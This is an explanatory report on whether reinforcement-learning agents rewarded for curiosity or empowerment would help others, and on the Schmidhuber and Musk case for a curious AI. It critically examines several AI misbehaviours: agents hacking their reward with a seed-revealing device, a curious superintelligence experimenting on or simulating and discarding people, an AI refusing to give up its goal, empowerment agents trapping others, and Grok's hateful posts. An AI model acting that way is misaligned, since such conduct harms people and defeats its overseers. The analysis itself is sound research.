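# Do agents driven by curiosity or empowerment cooperate with and help others?

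## What these objectives reward, and what would count as prosocial

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and its next observation. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to increase the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less because the algorithm multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

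Designers usually base an agent's reward on a particular task, using measures such as points in a game or distance to a target. This is called extrinsic reward. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) explains the alternative with two students, one who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting and one who does it for the grade. An agent with a task-agnostic objective is like the first student. The program computes the agent's reward from the agent's interaction with its surroundings, without reference to a particular task. One reason to build such rewards is that many tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random never finds it.

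Some researchers and founders argue that a curious AI would come to value people, while others expect such an agent to cause harm. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the agent is rewarded for.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures control using two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to learn an outcome. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have 2, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. If someone sets a switch on or off at random, the switch and a lamp it controls share 1 bit, while the switch and a lamp that flickers regardless of it share 0.

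Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of "how much control or influence" an agent has, in the words that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the one-step version for a state s as

E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each action in s. The original definition uses the agent's later observation in place of S′. The information inside the maximum equals H(S′|s) − H(S′|A, s), the variety of next states minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. So an agent scores high where it can bring about many different outcomes and do so reliably.

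Suppose an agent is on a grid where every move works as intended. In the open, its four moves lead to four different cells, so the second term is zero, and equal probabilities give log2(4) = 2 bits. In a dead end with one exit, three of the moves run into a wall. The agent can only leave or stay, so empowerment falls to log2(2) = 1 bit. If the exit is blocked, empowerment is zero. Noise can also reduce empowerment. On ice so slippery that every move lands the agent on a random neighbouring cell, four outcomes are still possible, but the choice of action carries no information about them, so empowerment is zero.

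Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the maximum measures what the agent could do. The action probabilities that reach the maximum are used to score the state. The agent then heads for high-scoring states and need not act with those probabilities. Effective empowerment, which Belikov calls on-policy empowerment, drops the maximum and measures the information that actions carry under a given behaviour. In the dead end, an agent that picks among its four moves at random leaves a quarter of the time and stays three quarters of the time, so its effective empowerment is 0.81 bits out of the 1 available.

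Most empowerment calculations use a sequence of n actions instead of one. In a 10-by-10 maze from the original work, which Salge and colleagues reproduce, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). The length of this horizon affects the score considerably. With a one-step horizon, the middle of a small locked room scores the same as an open field. The score also depends on the agent's sensors. When the grid contained a pushable box, empowerment rose near the box only if the agent could perceive where the box was. Both choices also matter when an agent's actions affect others. If the agent causes damage that affects it only after the horizon, or that its sensors never register, its score does not fall.

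### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards rely on a predictive model, often a neural network, that guesses the next observation from the current one and the action. In the simplest version, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the reward is the size of the model's mistake:

r = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on this type of reward, with no extrinsic reward, in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the game score rose even though it was not used in training. As bricks disappear, the wall forms patterns that the model has not yet learned, and the agent sees more of these patterns by hitting more bricks.

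The standard objection to rewarding prediction error is the noisy television. Random static never becomes predictable, so the agent's prediction error never shrinks and the reward never runs out. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a 3D maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent learned to reach the goal far more slowly, though some runs eventually got there.

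Learning progress is the usual remedy. It pays for the improvement in the model's predictions:

r = error before the update − error after the update

In principle, a model's predictions show no lasting improvement on static or on anything it has already mastered. Oudeyer's review, *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), describes a robot in the Playground Experiment that chose what to do with its legs, head and simulated voice according to where it expected its predictions to improve most.

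Learning progress is harder to estimate than to define. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared agents in a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells displayed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels and the other half displayed fresh static on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model's average error on the learnable half was 2.35 for an agent wandering at random. It was 7.11 for the prediction-error agent, which had stopped visiting that half within the first few thousand steps. The agent with one-step learning progress ended at 2.94, worse than random wandering, because the change in error after a single update is a very noisy estimate of progress. The paper's own method, which subtracts a learned estimate of how much error no training can remove, reached 1.86. A random walk does well in a grid without obstacles, so the ranking may not carry over to harder worlds. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025)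 treats robust exploration near noise as an open problem.

Other agents are hard to place in this scheme. A neighbour with learnable habits yields learning progress only until the model has learned them. A neighbour whose behaviour the model can't learn has much the same effect as the television.

### Compression progress and open futures

Schmidhuber later recast curiosity in terms of compression. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) the agent stores everything it has observed and done, and keeps looking for a shorter description of that history. The law of gravity is the stock example, since one short formula replaces many separate records of falling apples. If C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs for history h, the reward is

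r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

The old and improved compressors have to be compared on the same history, because otherwise a change in the data could be mistaken for a change in the compressor. If the old compressor needs 10,000 bits and the improved one needs 9,400, the agent gets a one-time reward of 600. An agent gets no reward for sitting in a dark room, because the record is already about as short as it can get, or for watching a screen of white noise, because no compressor can shorten that record.

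Future-state maximisation drops the model's improvement from the reward and counts what remains reachable. The agent chooses actions that keep the largest variety of later states or observations open. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains a version by Wissner-Gross and Freer, in which a cart keeps a pole balanced because an upright pole leaves more possible futures than a fallen one. A more recent version, the maximum occupancy principle, pays for variety along the whole path of actions and states. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives its value as the expected sum over time of

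γ^t [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t)]

with weights α and β for variety in actions and in outcomes. An action that leads irreversibly to a state with nothing further to do gets almost no weight, as *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows. That is enough to produce conduct that looks purposeful. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found agents switching between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about where they were, though the objective contains no preference for food.

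These objectives differ sharply in how they treat H(S′|s, a), the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the current state and action are known. Empowerment penalises this uncertainty, while raw prediction error rewards it, as does maximum occupancy when β is positive. The same unpredictable neighbour can therefore lower the reward of an agent driven by empowerment and raise the reward of an agent driven by either of the other two objectives.

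In an agent that is alone, the objectives favour the following behaviour.

| Objective | What a lone agent tends to do | Where it can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Moves to places where its actions have many reliable effects | At a controllable object with many settings |
| Prediction-error curiosity | Seeks whatever its model gets wrong | At a source of noise |
| Learning progress | Practises what it is currently getting better at predicting | Near noise, if it estimates progress badly |
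| Compression progress | Looks for regularities it has not yet found | When its compressor can improve no further |
| Future-state maximisation | Avoids traps and death, keeps moving | Among random outcomes, if these count as variety |

Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment and curiosity are complements. An agent that already has high empowerment has no reason to explore, even if it knows little about the rest of its world, whereas a curious agent may enter a place it cannot control.

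### Four grades of prosocial behaviour

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others. Some kinds are much harder to achieve than others, and we can infer little about the hard kinds from evidence of the easy ones, so it helps to grade them by difficulty.

The least demanding level of prosocial behaviour is avoiding harm. A delivery robot that parks its cart beside a doorway instead of in it helps no one, but people can still get through. *Be Considerate* (2021) formalises this by giving an agent an estimate of what other agents may want to do later, so it can weigh how its side effects would change their prospects.

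Coordinating means fitting one's actions to another's when both gain and neither has a reason to defect, as when two people carry a table through a door. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in two-player Pong when curiosity drove both paddles. The rallies grew longer until they broke the game emulator. This is weak evidence about separate agents, however, because the two players shared part of one neural network and a single learner chose both moves.

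Cooperating against temptation is harder. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. Suppose two agents pick apples in an orchard that regrows only if they leave some fruit. If both hold back, they get 3 apples each. If both strip the trees, they get 1 each. If only one strips them, that agent gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent therefore gets more apples by stripping the trees, whatever the other does. An agent reaches this grade if it holds back anyway and keeps doing so when cheating is easy.

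The strongest form of prosocial behavior is help that leaves the helper worse off. For example, an agent stops foraging to open a door for another agent that is stuck, and ends up with less food than if it had walked past.

By definition, an agent that perfectly maximises its own empowerment helps others only when doing so does not reduce its empowerment on balance. It can still lose something else by helping, such as food, energy or game points. A simulation study that reports help at a loss to the helper should state what the helper lost and whether its training rewarded that quantity.

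Agents can also interact often without benefiting anyone. Belikov describes two agents that send each other arbitrary messages and answer each one predictably. Each gets a high empowerment reward because its message fully determines the reply it observes, but the exchange accomplishes nothing else.

### Whose control or knowledge counts

A self-directed objective counts only the agent's own control, knowledge or options. All the formulas above are of this type. Another agent affects the reward only by changing what the first agent can do, observe or learn. An other-directed objective counts another agent's control or options, or the first agent's effect on that other agent. Belikov distinguishes several possibilities, including raising other agents' control and raising one's own influence over them. In what Belikov calls joint empowerment, a group of communicating agents forms a kind of organism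 that can optimise an objective of its own. Members do not automatically serve that objective by each pursuing their own empowerment. From here on, this report uses "joint empowerment" in a simpler sense, to mean an objective that adds up the empowerment of several agents.

An objective that takes other agents into account may still reward working against them. Hibbard wrote a program for the board game Othello and found that it played much better when he added a feature equal to the number of moves available to it minus the number available to its opponent. He expects that any agent competing with others for what it wants will likewise widen its own options and narrow theirs.

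Rewarding an agent for increasing a person's empowerment helps, but the agent can still leave that person worse off. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a robot that scores states by a human's empowerment. Because empowerment makes no reference to goals, the robot can prefer an interface that gives the person vast influence over things they don't care about to one that would let them reach every goal they might hold.

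When an agent with a self-directed objective helps another, the help is a by-product of pursuing that objective and may stop when circumstances change. Help is the intended result when the designer includes the other agent's options in the reward, so the open questions are whether the training works and what side effects it has.

### Why a team reward spoils the test

Many experiments add curiosity or empowerment to a reward for the team's success. If the agents then cooperate, the result can't show what curiosity or empowerment would do alone, because the team reward already encourages cooperation.

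Curiosity can help an agent find a rewarded goal without giving it a preference for that goal. Burda and colleagues placed a single agent in a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the far room and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Curiosity drove the search, but the far room was the goal only because the extrinsic reward made it so. Similarly, if agents learn to help a teammate when trained with both curiosity and a reward for helping, this doesn't show that curiosity alone would lead them to help. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs runs with the team reward alone, with the task-agnostic objective alone, and with both. Only the second tests whether curiosity or empowerment is enough by itself.

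Experimenters can also introduce extrinsic reward unintentionally. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game because, in Breakout, an agent whose only reward is a point for each moment alive will score well. In a simulation with several agents, a rule that ends the episode when any one of them dies would have a similar effect. Each agent would have a reason to keep the others alive, and its protective behaviour might be due entirely to that rule.

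The environment can also partly explain what curious agents do. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents score well in many games because designers place novelty along the path to success, though in a few games, including Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than one acting at random. Curious agents would likewise look cooperative in a world where the only new things lie behind a door that takes two agents to open.

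### What each kind of evidence can show

Informal arguments can show what would have to be true for a curious AI to value people, or for one driven by empowerment to dominate them, but they can't settle whether it is true. Mathematical results can, for agents and worlds that fit their assumptions. These results need definitions that cover more than one agent, however, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula for empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

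Simulations of agents with self-directed objectives are the most direct test of whether prosocial behaviour appears without being designed into the reward. Researchers can use them to show that it can and, by changing one condition at a time, to find out what it depends on, though only in worlds much simpler than ours. Simulations in which the reward explicitly refers to another agent instead test whether a designer can specify helpful behaviour without knowing that agent's goals.

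Trials with people test whether a higher calculated score means that someone gets more done or feels more in control. Even a good result doesn't show what happens to bystanders, the people or agents whom the assistant affects but isn't trained to help. Tests on bystanders check for disempowerment, which means that someone has less empowerment than they would under a reference policy, such as one where the assistant does nothing.

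## Arguments that a curious AI would value people

The best-known advocates of this idea are Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who proposed compression progress, and Elon Musk, who in 2023 presented a version of it as the safety plan for his new AI company, xAI. Both start from the claim that people are interesting, but they differ on how long an AI's interest would last and what would follow from it.

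### What Schmidhuber and Musk expect

Schmidhuber expects advanced AIs to behave like scientists. In remarks collected on organism.earth, he says they will be "super interested" in how human civilisation gave rise to them. They would have to study life, history and the people who built them to explain their own origins. A 2017 interview in The Hindu states the hopeful conclusion in its title, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*.

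But he doesn't expect this interest to last. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he predicted that life would fascinate AIs until they understood it, and that other AIs would then be their most interesting source of information. He gave a similar answer in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, when the consultancy BCG asked him whether superintelligence was dangerous. He said that frogs are mostly interested in frogs and politicians in politicians, so superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in each other. He added that people are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans.

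Schmidhuber therefore has two separate reasons for optimism. He expects AIs to protect people at first because they find them fascinating, and to leave them alone once they lose interest. The second reason has little to do with curiosity. The comparison with ants is also not very comforting, because builders pave over any colony in their way even though ants survive as a group.

Musk's version of the argument depends on the AI staying interested in people. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Musk says a maximally curious AI that tries to understand the universe would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He thinks programming morality into an AI would be worse, because someone has to decide whose morality to use. He also worries that an AI with a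 precise description of good behaviour could flip into doing the opposite, which is known as the Waluigi effect. Alexander replies that he has seen little evidence of such flips in practice, and that a curious AI could flip too, into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

More recently, Musk has talked about truth more than curiosity. Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, quotes him as saying that "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe" AI. Unlike curiosity, which affects what an AI looks for, truthfulness limits what it asserts, so a truthful AI could report accurately on people it was harming.

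Musk's view of the outcome may also have changed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz is a critic paraphrasing Musk, but if he is right, Musk has given up the part of his 2023 claim that mattered most to other people, which was human survival.

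### The argument in premises

Neither man sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to need three premises.

1. People are a rich source of new things for the AI to learn, richer than whatever could take their place.
2. The AI will preserve a source for as long as it is rich.
3. Preserving people means treating them well.

A good case for the first two would combine several arguments. People keep producing new languages, theories, quarrels and works of art, so the supply of things to learn keeps growing. Humanity is also the only nearby source for the history of how AI came about. Extinction would be irreversible, so an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want to study has a reason to avoid destroying the only civilisation it has found. Keeping people alive would also take few resources, since one planet is a tiny share of the matter and energy that a superintelligence might eventually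 reach.

This argument is serious when applied to an AI that has learned little about people, but it gets weaker as the AI learns more. Its third premise also needs support that the other two don't provide.

### Interesting to whom?

Musk's comparison of Earth with Mars leaves out the observer. In Schmidhuber's own theory, how interesting data are depends on what the observer already knows and how they learn. *Driven by Compression Progress* gives the example of Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which is less popular than pop songs because most listeners can't find its structure. Listeners who have studied the style tend to like it more.

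An AI would differ from a person in what it knows and how it learns much more than one listener differs from another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) make this point in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, in objecting to the use of language models to pick out interesting tasks. Such a model imitates human judgements of what is worth learning, but what helps a human learn may not help an artificial system. They allow that general intelligences may eventually converge on a shared idea of what is interesting, but they don't assume it. The first premise therefore assumes something that Schmidhuber's recent technical work leaves open.

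An AI might also find people interesting for reasons that do them no good. Alexander imagines an AI that discovers that the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows from a few taste receptors. It might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

A curious agent could also study things other than people, building better and better models of clouds or of the shapes of pebbles on a beach. It might not even need the outside world. Rule 110 is a simple recipe for updating a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours, and it can in principle carry out any computation. An agent could run it in its own memory indefinitely and keep finding new patterns. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use Rule 110 as one of three sources of data for testing their theory of interestingness.

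If curiosity can attach to anything, a designer who wants an AI to be curious about people needs to add something. One option is a second drive to pay attention to people, perhaps triggered by faces and speech, as a baby's attention seems to be. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that progress on books or human faces earns reward but progress on meaningless sequences doesn't. Looks thinks human curiosity already works this way, since people care so much about faces and relationships.

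Adding either one means accepting that curiosity alone isn't enough to make an AI value people. An agent can also pay attention to people without caring about them, since studying faces all day doesn't by itself give it a reason to care whether they are smiling.

### The seed-revealing device

In a well-known counterexample, something other than people would reward a compression-driven agent far more than people could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised it with Schmidhuber in 2009, during the questions after Schmidhuber's talk at the Singularity Summit. He and Nate Soares retell it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

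The agent builds a device containing a pseudorandom number generator, which is a short program that turns a small secret number, called the seed, into a long sequence. The sequence looks like coin flips to anyone who doesn't have the seed. The device outputs the sequence and then reveals the seed.

Some illustrative numbers show the scale. Suppose the seed is 128 bits long, the output is a million bits, and the generator's program takes up 2,000 bits. Before the agent can use the seed, it has to store the output bit by bit. Afterwards it can replace the whole record with the generator and the seed. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, which here includes the revealed seed:

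C(p_old, h) ≈ 1,000,000 + 128 = 1,000,128 bits

C(p_new, h) ≈ 2,000 + 128 = 2,128 bits

r ≈ 998,000 bits

A 100,000-word novel takes up about a million bits after good compression, so understanding its text perfectly could hardly save more than a million bits. The device saves that many in a fraction of a second, and the agent can build as many devices as it likes.

The theory doesn't obviously rule out the device. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent looks for new regularities or creates them, and the paper's examples work on a similar principle. One is a drawing of a butterfly and a vase made from a fractal pattern of circles. It looks intricate until the viewer learns the construction rule, which shortens the viewer's description of the drawing and so produces the reward.

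Schmidhuber's best reply is that the trick would become boring, because in his theory agents lose interest in whatever they can already compress. Whether an agent would lose interest in the device depends on what counts as the compressor, which the formula does not fully specify.

In the paper's simplest measure, the compressor is a program that reproduces the agent's history, and its score is the program's length. Under this measure, the agent gets a reward again for every new seed. The second device gives slightly more reward than the first, because the agent already has the generator and saves the full million bits.

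But the compressor might instead be a general method, such as a trained neural network, that the agent can apply to any data. In that case, the rule about using the same history supports Schmidhuber's position. When the second seed appears, the agent has to run the old compressor on a history that already contains that seed. If the old compressor has learned to look for seeds and expand them, it will describe the second sequence in about 128 bits, just as the new one does, so the difference and the reward are both close to zero.

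This is a good reply to the device as Yudkowsky described it, but the agent could still satisfy its curiosity without people. Once it had learned all it could from one trick, it could build machines that generate harder puzzles, with regularities that its compressor couldn't yet find. Some of these puzzles might amount to real mathematics.

Looks, who credits the same thought experiment to Steve Rayhawk, considers a different reply, about computing time. Without being shown the seed, an agent could in principle store the first 128 or so bits of the output and a routine that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. This description is about as short as one that contains the seed, so learning the seed saves nothing if only length counts.

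Schmidhuber's paper also proposes a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time, so halving the time lowers the measure by one bit. With the numbers above, trying all 2^128 seeds would add about 135 bits, and running the generator once would add about 20. The revealed seed would then be worth roughly 115 bits instead of nearly a million. For an n-bit seed that produces 2^n bits of output, Looks finds a gain of at most about log n.

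But no real computer could try 2^128 seeds, so a real agent has to store the million bits, and it gets the large reward when the seed appears. Looks concludes that an agent with unlimited computing time would avoid the problem, but that it remains for the limited agents that Schmidhuber's principle is meant for.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who already hopes an AI will like art and science tends to stop at the first pleasant way of satisfying its objective, without asking what would satisfy it most efficiently. They cite a 1970s experiment in which Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with low population growth. Some beetles evolved to lay fewer eggs, some to mature more slowly, and some to eat larvae, but none evolved restraint about food. The result shows that selection can meet a target in ways nobody would choose. However, Yudkowsky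 and Soares go too far when they say that it tests the hypothesis that non-human optimisers would be humane, since one experiment on beetle populations is weak evidence about curious machines.

### Would the AI keep people, and how?

Suppose that people do turn out to be the richest thing around. The second premise still requires them to stay that way.

Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it already counts against this. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give a mathematical version of how interest fades. They ask how likely an agent is to find another regularity in some data, given how long it has gone without finding one. Let m be the complexity in bits of the model with which the agent made its last breakthrough, and let t be the complexity it has reached since without a new one. Leaving out smaller terms, the chance of any further breakthrough is about

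2^−(t − m)

Each extra bit without progress halves the chance, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of about a thousand. An agent that follows this rule should move to whatever has most recently produced progress.

The result holds for fixed strings of data drawn from particular probability distributions, and it involves running times that no physical computer could reach. People keep doing new things, so a living population isn't a fixed string. This is a proponent's best answer, and it may well be right for a long time. However, new behaviour rewards a curious AI only if it follows patterns that the AI hasn't already learned. Alexander suspects that an AI that had studied human flourishing for a thousand years would start to find the idea of a civilisation of sentient lizard-people more interesting.

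Even an agent with a lasting interest in people might not need them alive. Schmidhuber's agent keeps its whole history because the data are "holy", but this protects the record of people rather than the people themselves. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations that use few resources to learn the general principles of intelligent life. For many purposes, the simulated people could be as crude as the residents of the game SimCity.

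A proponent could answer that a simulation contains only what its maker knows to put in, so an AI that understands people badly would learn more from real people than from simulated ones. This seems right, but it means that people's safety again depends on the AI's ignorance about them.

The third premise is the weakest. Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. He also lists what a powerful and curious AI might do with people even if it fully intended to keep them. It might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep everyone in tanks and poke them to see what happens. He notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but once they had their results, they went back to experiments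 such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

A journalist raised the same worry in Fortune (2023) when Musk announced his plan. The article compared the plan to Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

These examples are lurid, but curiosity rewards do give an agent a reason to experiment on people rather than just watch them. Experiments produce data faster and are better at separating causes from coincidences. Schmidhuber's theory describes agents that choose their own experiments, and its formula doesn't penalize painful experiments more than harmless ones. Human researchers have ethics committees to guard against the same problem. Schmidhuber explicitly sets aside the question of whether curiosity can be harmful and "kill the cat".

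Proponents might make a stronger case by comparing the AI to a zoologist watching wild animals. Field researchers often keep their distance because an animal that reacts to the observer stops behaving normally. An AI that wanted to understand a free society would have a similar reason to leave one intact. But a zoologist who keeps their distance may also let the animals starve. At best, this argument shows that a curious AI would avoid harming people, which is the lowest of the four grades of prosocial behaviour. Musk's stated goal of an age of plenty would also require active help.

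Alexander also objects to making curiosity an AI's basic goal, whatever the likely effects. If an AI follows orders, people can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but they can't do this if curiosity is its basic goal. The objection depends on people being able to build an AI that reliably follows orders, which he says they can't yet do. It is still a reply to Musk's point about whose morality to program, because Musk would also be choosing the AI's goal for everyone, and his choice would be harder to reverse.

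### Would a capable AI be curious at all?

So far we have assumed that the AI is curious. Some optimists think that any sufficiently intelligent system would become curious on its own, because it has to learn about the world to achieve anything. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*.

They distinguish between the function of curiosity, which is to gather information likely to be useful, and the feeling that motivates humans to do it. People gather information partly because they enjoy finding things out. An AI could instead estimate how much an observation would improve its later decisions (the value of information), and investigate when that benefit outweighs the time and resources needed.

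The obvious difficulty is that some information proves useful in ways nobody could have foreseen. For example, someone might poke at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could learn from such cases that odd things are sometimes worth a look, and adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises and discoloured soil when that takes little effort. It would explore without enjoying it, and would stop once exploring was no longer useful. As an example, they imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy trying different kinds, then turns the remaining galaxies into the best kind.

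This is a strong argument against expecting human-like curiosity by default. The two authors consider the calculating kind of mind the most likely outcome but not a certain one, and they allow that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

This objection has less force against Musk's plan to build in curiosity on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That could happen if the drive served some other goal. But they also argue that an AI whose only goal is to make titanium cubes would refuse to become one that pursues happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery above everything else would refuse to give discovery up.

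It is hard to build in the right kind of curiosity. Alexander imagines trainers who reward an AI whenever it acts curious. It explores Mayan ruins, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test. But it might have learned to want complete knowledge of the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by destroying the solar system, since there would be nothing left to know. An agent that is curious only about things that already exist would explore just as well in training, but might later forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated. Alexander says this problem affects any goal that developers try to instil by reward, but he thinks the goals that nearly match the intended curiosity are unusually nasty.

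Schmidhuber doesn't expect all AIs to be curious scientists. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he says that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He expects that once someone publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their systems many different goals, often in conflict with human ones, and competition for resources will decide which goals survive. His optimism about curious AIs therefore covers only some of the AIs he expects to exist, and his argument about fascination doesn't help predict whether the curious ones would win that competition.

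### How far thought experiments go

Most of the evidence on both sides consists of imagined cases. One clear case, however unlikely in practice, is enough to show that an objective permits harm. For example, if building seed-revealing devices earns more compression progress than looking after people, the objective alone does not guarantee that people will be safe.

A curiosity reward alone does not determine how a trained system will behave. The learning algorithm may never find the policy that would earn the agent the most reward. Burda and colleagues' noisy television experiment is a mild example, since some of their agents reached the goal of the maze anyway. Behaviour also depends on what else the designers reward and on how much power the agent has.

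The optimists' arguments have the same limits. Musk describes one way a curious AI could treat people well, which shows only that curiosity and good treatment are compatible. But he is proposing a safety plan, so he needs good treatment to be the usual result. The critics have shown that good treatment isn't guaranteed, but not that it would be rare, although the case for expecting harm gets stronger as the imagined AI gets better at finding whatever maximises its reward.

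### Is Grok a test of the claim?

The matter may no longer seem hypothetical, because Musk's company xAI has released several versions of Grok, a chatbot that also posts on his social network X, since 2023. In a report for investors, Contrary Research describes xAI's mission as building an AI that is "maximally truth-seeking" and focused on understanding the universe.

Grok would be a test of Musk's claim only if xAI had trained it with a reward for discovery and that reward accounted for a good part of its behaviour. A mission statement doesn't establish either condition. Large language models usually learn first by predicting text that their developers have selected, and then through rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The first stage does reduce prediction error, but the model doesn't select its training text, and it isn't rewarded for seeking out what it hasn't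 yet learned, as it would be under a curiosity reward. A model trained in this way can sound inquisitive because the people who wrote its training text were inquisitive.

According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the industry's standard safety report. Outsiders therefore had little official information about the model at release.

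That same week, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler", as Fortune (2025) reported, and xAI staff had to delete most of the more offensive posts. A company can therefore announce truth-seeking as its aim and still release a system that spreads hatred. The episode also raises doubts about how carefully xAI tested Grok. Safety at xAI may not have improved since. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company's former safety team had left, and that Musk had dismissed such teams as powerless and useful only for reassuring outsiders.

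None of this shows how a curious AI would treat people. Nobody has traced the posts to a curiosity reward, and chatbots without one have also produced vile text. Grok's good behaviour on other days is equally weak evidence for Musk's view. A fair test would compare two versions of the same model, one with an added reward for learning new things, in situations where they could learn more about people by deceiving or hurting them.

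## Mathematical results on agents that seek control or knowledge

Imagined examples can show what an objective permits, but in a small enough world we can also calculate what an agent with that objective would do and how it would treat another agent. How an agent driven by empowerment treats another depends mostly on the world they share.

### The bathroom and the well

*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) describes two agents, A and B, outside a bathroom with room for one. Each can stay where it is or move, and each can see who is inside. While the bathroom is empty, each agent can bring about two outcomes, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. If A goes in, A still has 1 bit because it can stay or leave, but B has none because it can only wait.

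The agents do best together if both stay outside the bathroom. But A is sure to keep its bit of control only if it is inside, because when A is outside, B can take that bit away by going in. An agent that counts only its own control therefore goes in and stays there, even though it has no use for the bathroom.

Capdepuy's second example replaces the bathroom with a well. An agent that climbs in can't get out unless the other one helps. Capdepuy calls this a collaborative setting because both agents do best when the well is empty. But A gains nothing by rescuing B, because A has two choices, and so 1 bit of empowerment, either way. If B is in the well, A can leave B there or pull B out. If the well is empty, A can stay out or climb in.

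The result gets worse for B if A looks further ahead. Suppose A plans two moves and B makes none. If B starts in the well, A can bring about three outcomes: B still in the well, nobody in it, or A in it after pulling B out and climbing in. That gives A log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. If the well starts empty, A can bring about only two outcomes, which gives it 1 bit. A therefore scores higher when B is trapped, because B is then one more thing that A can change.

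### A prisoner's dilemma in bits

Two agents can also harm each other when both would be better off holding back. Suppose A and B work in adjoining rooms, in a world where actions have no random effects. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach and tell apart. Each agent can reach 8 such states, so each has 3 bits of empowerment.

Each agent can also lock a door that the other uses. An agent that locks the door gets a workbench to itself, which doubles the number of states it can reach. The other agent loses access to most of its tools and can reach only a quarter as many states as before. Measured in bits, the first agent gains 1 and the other loses 2.

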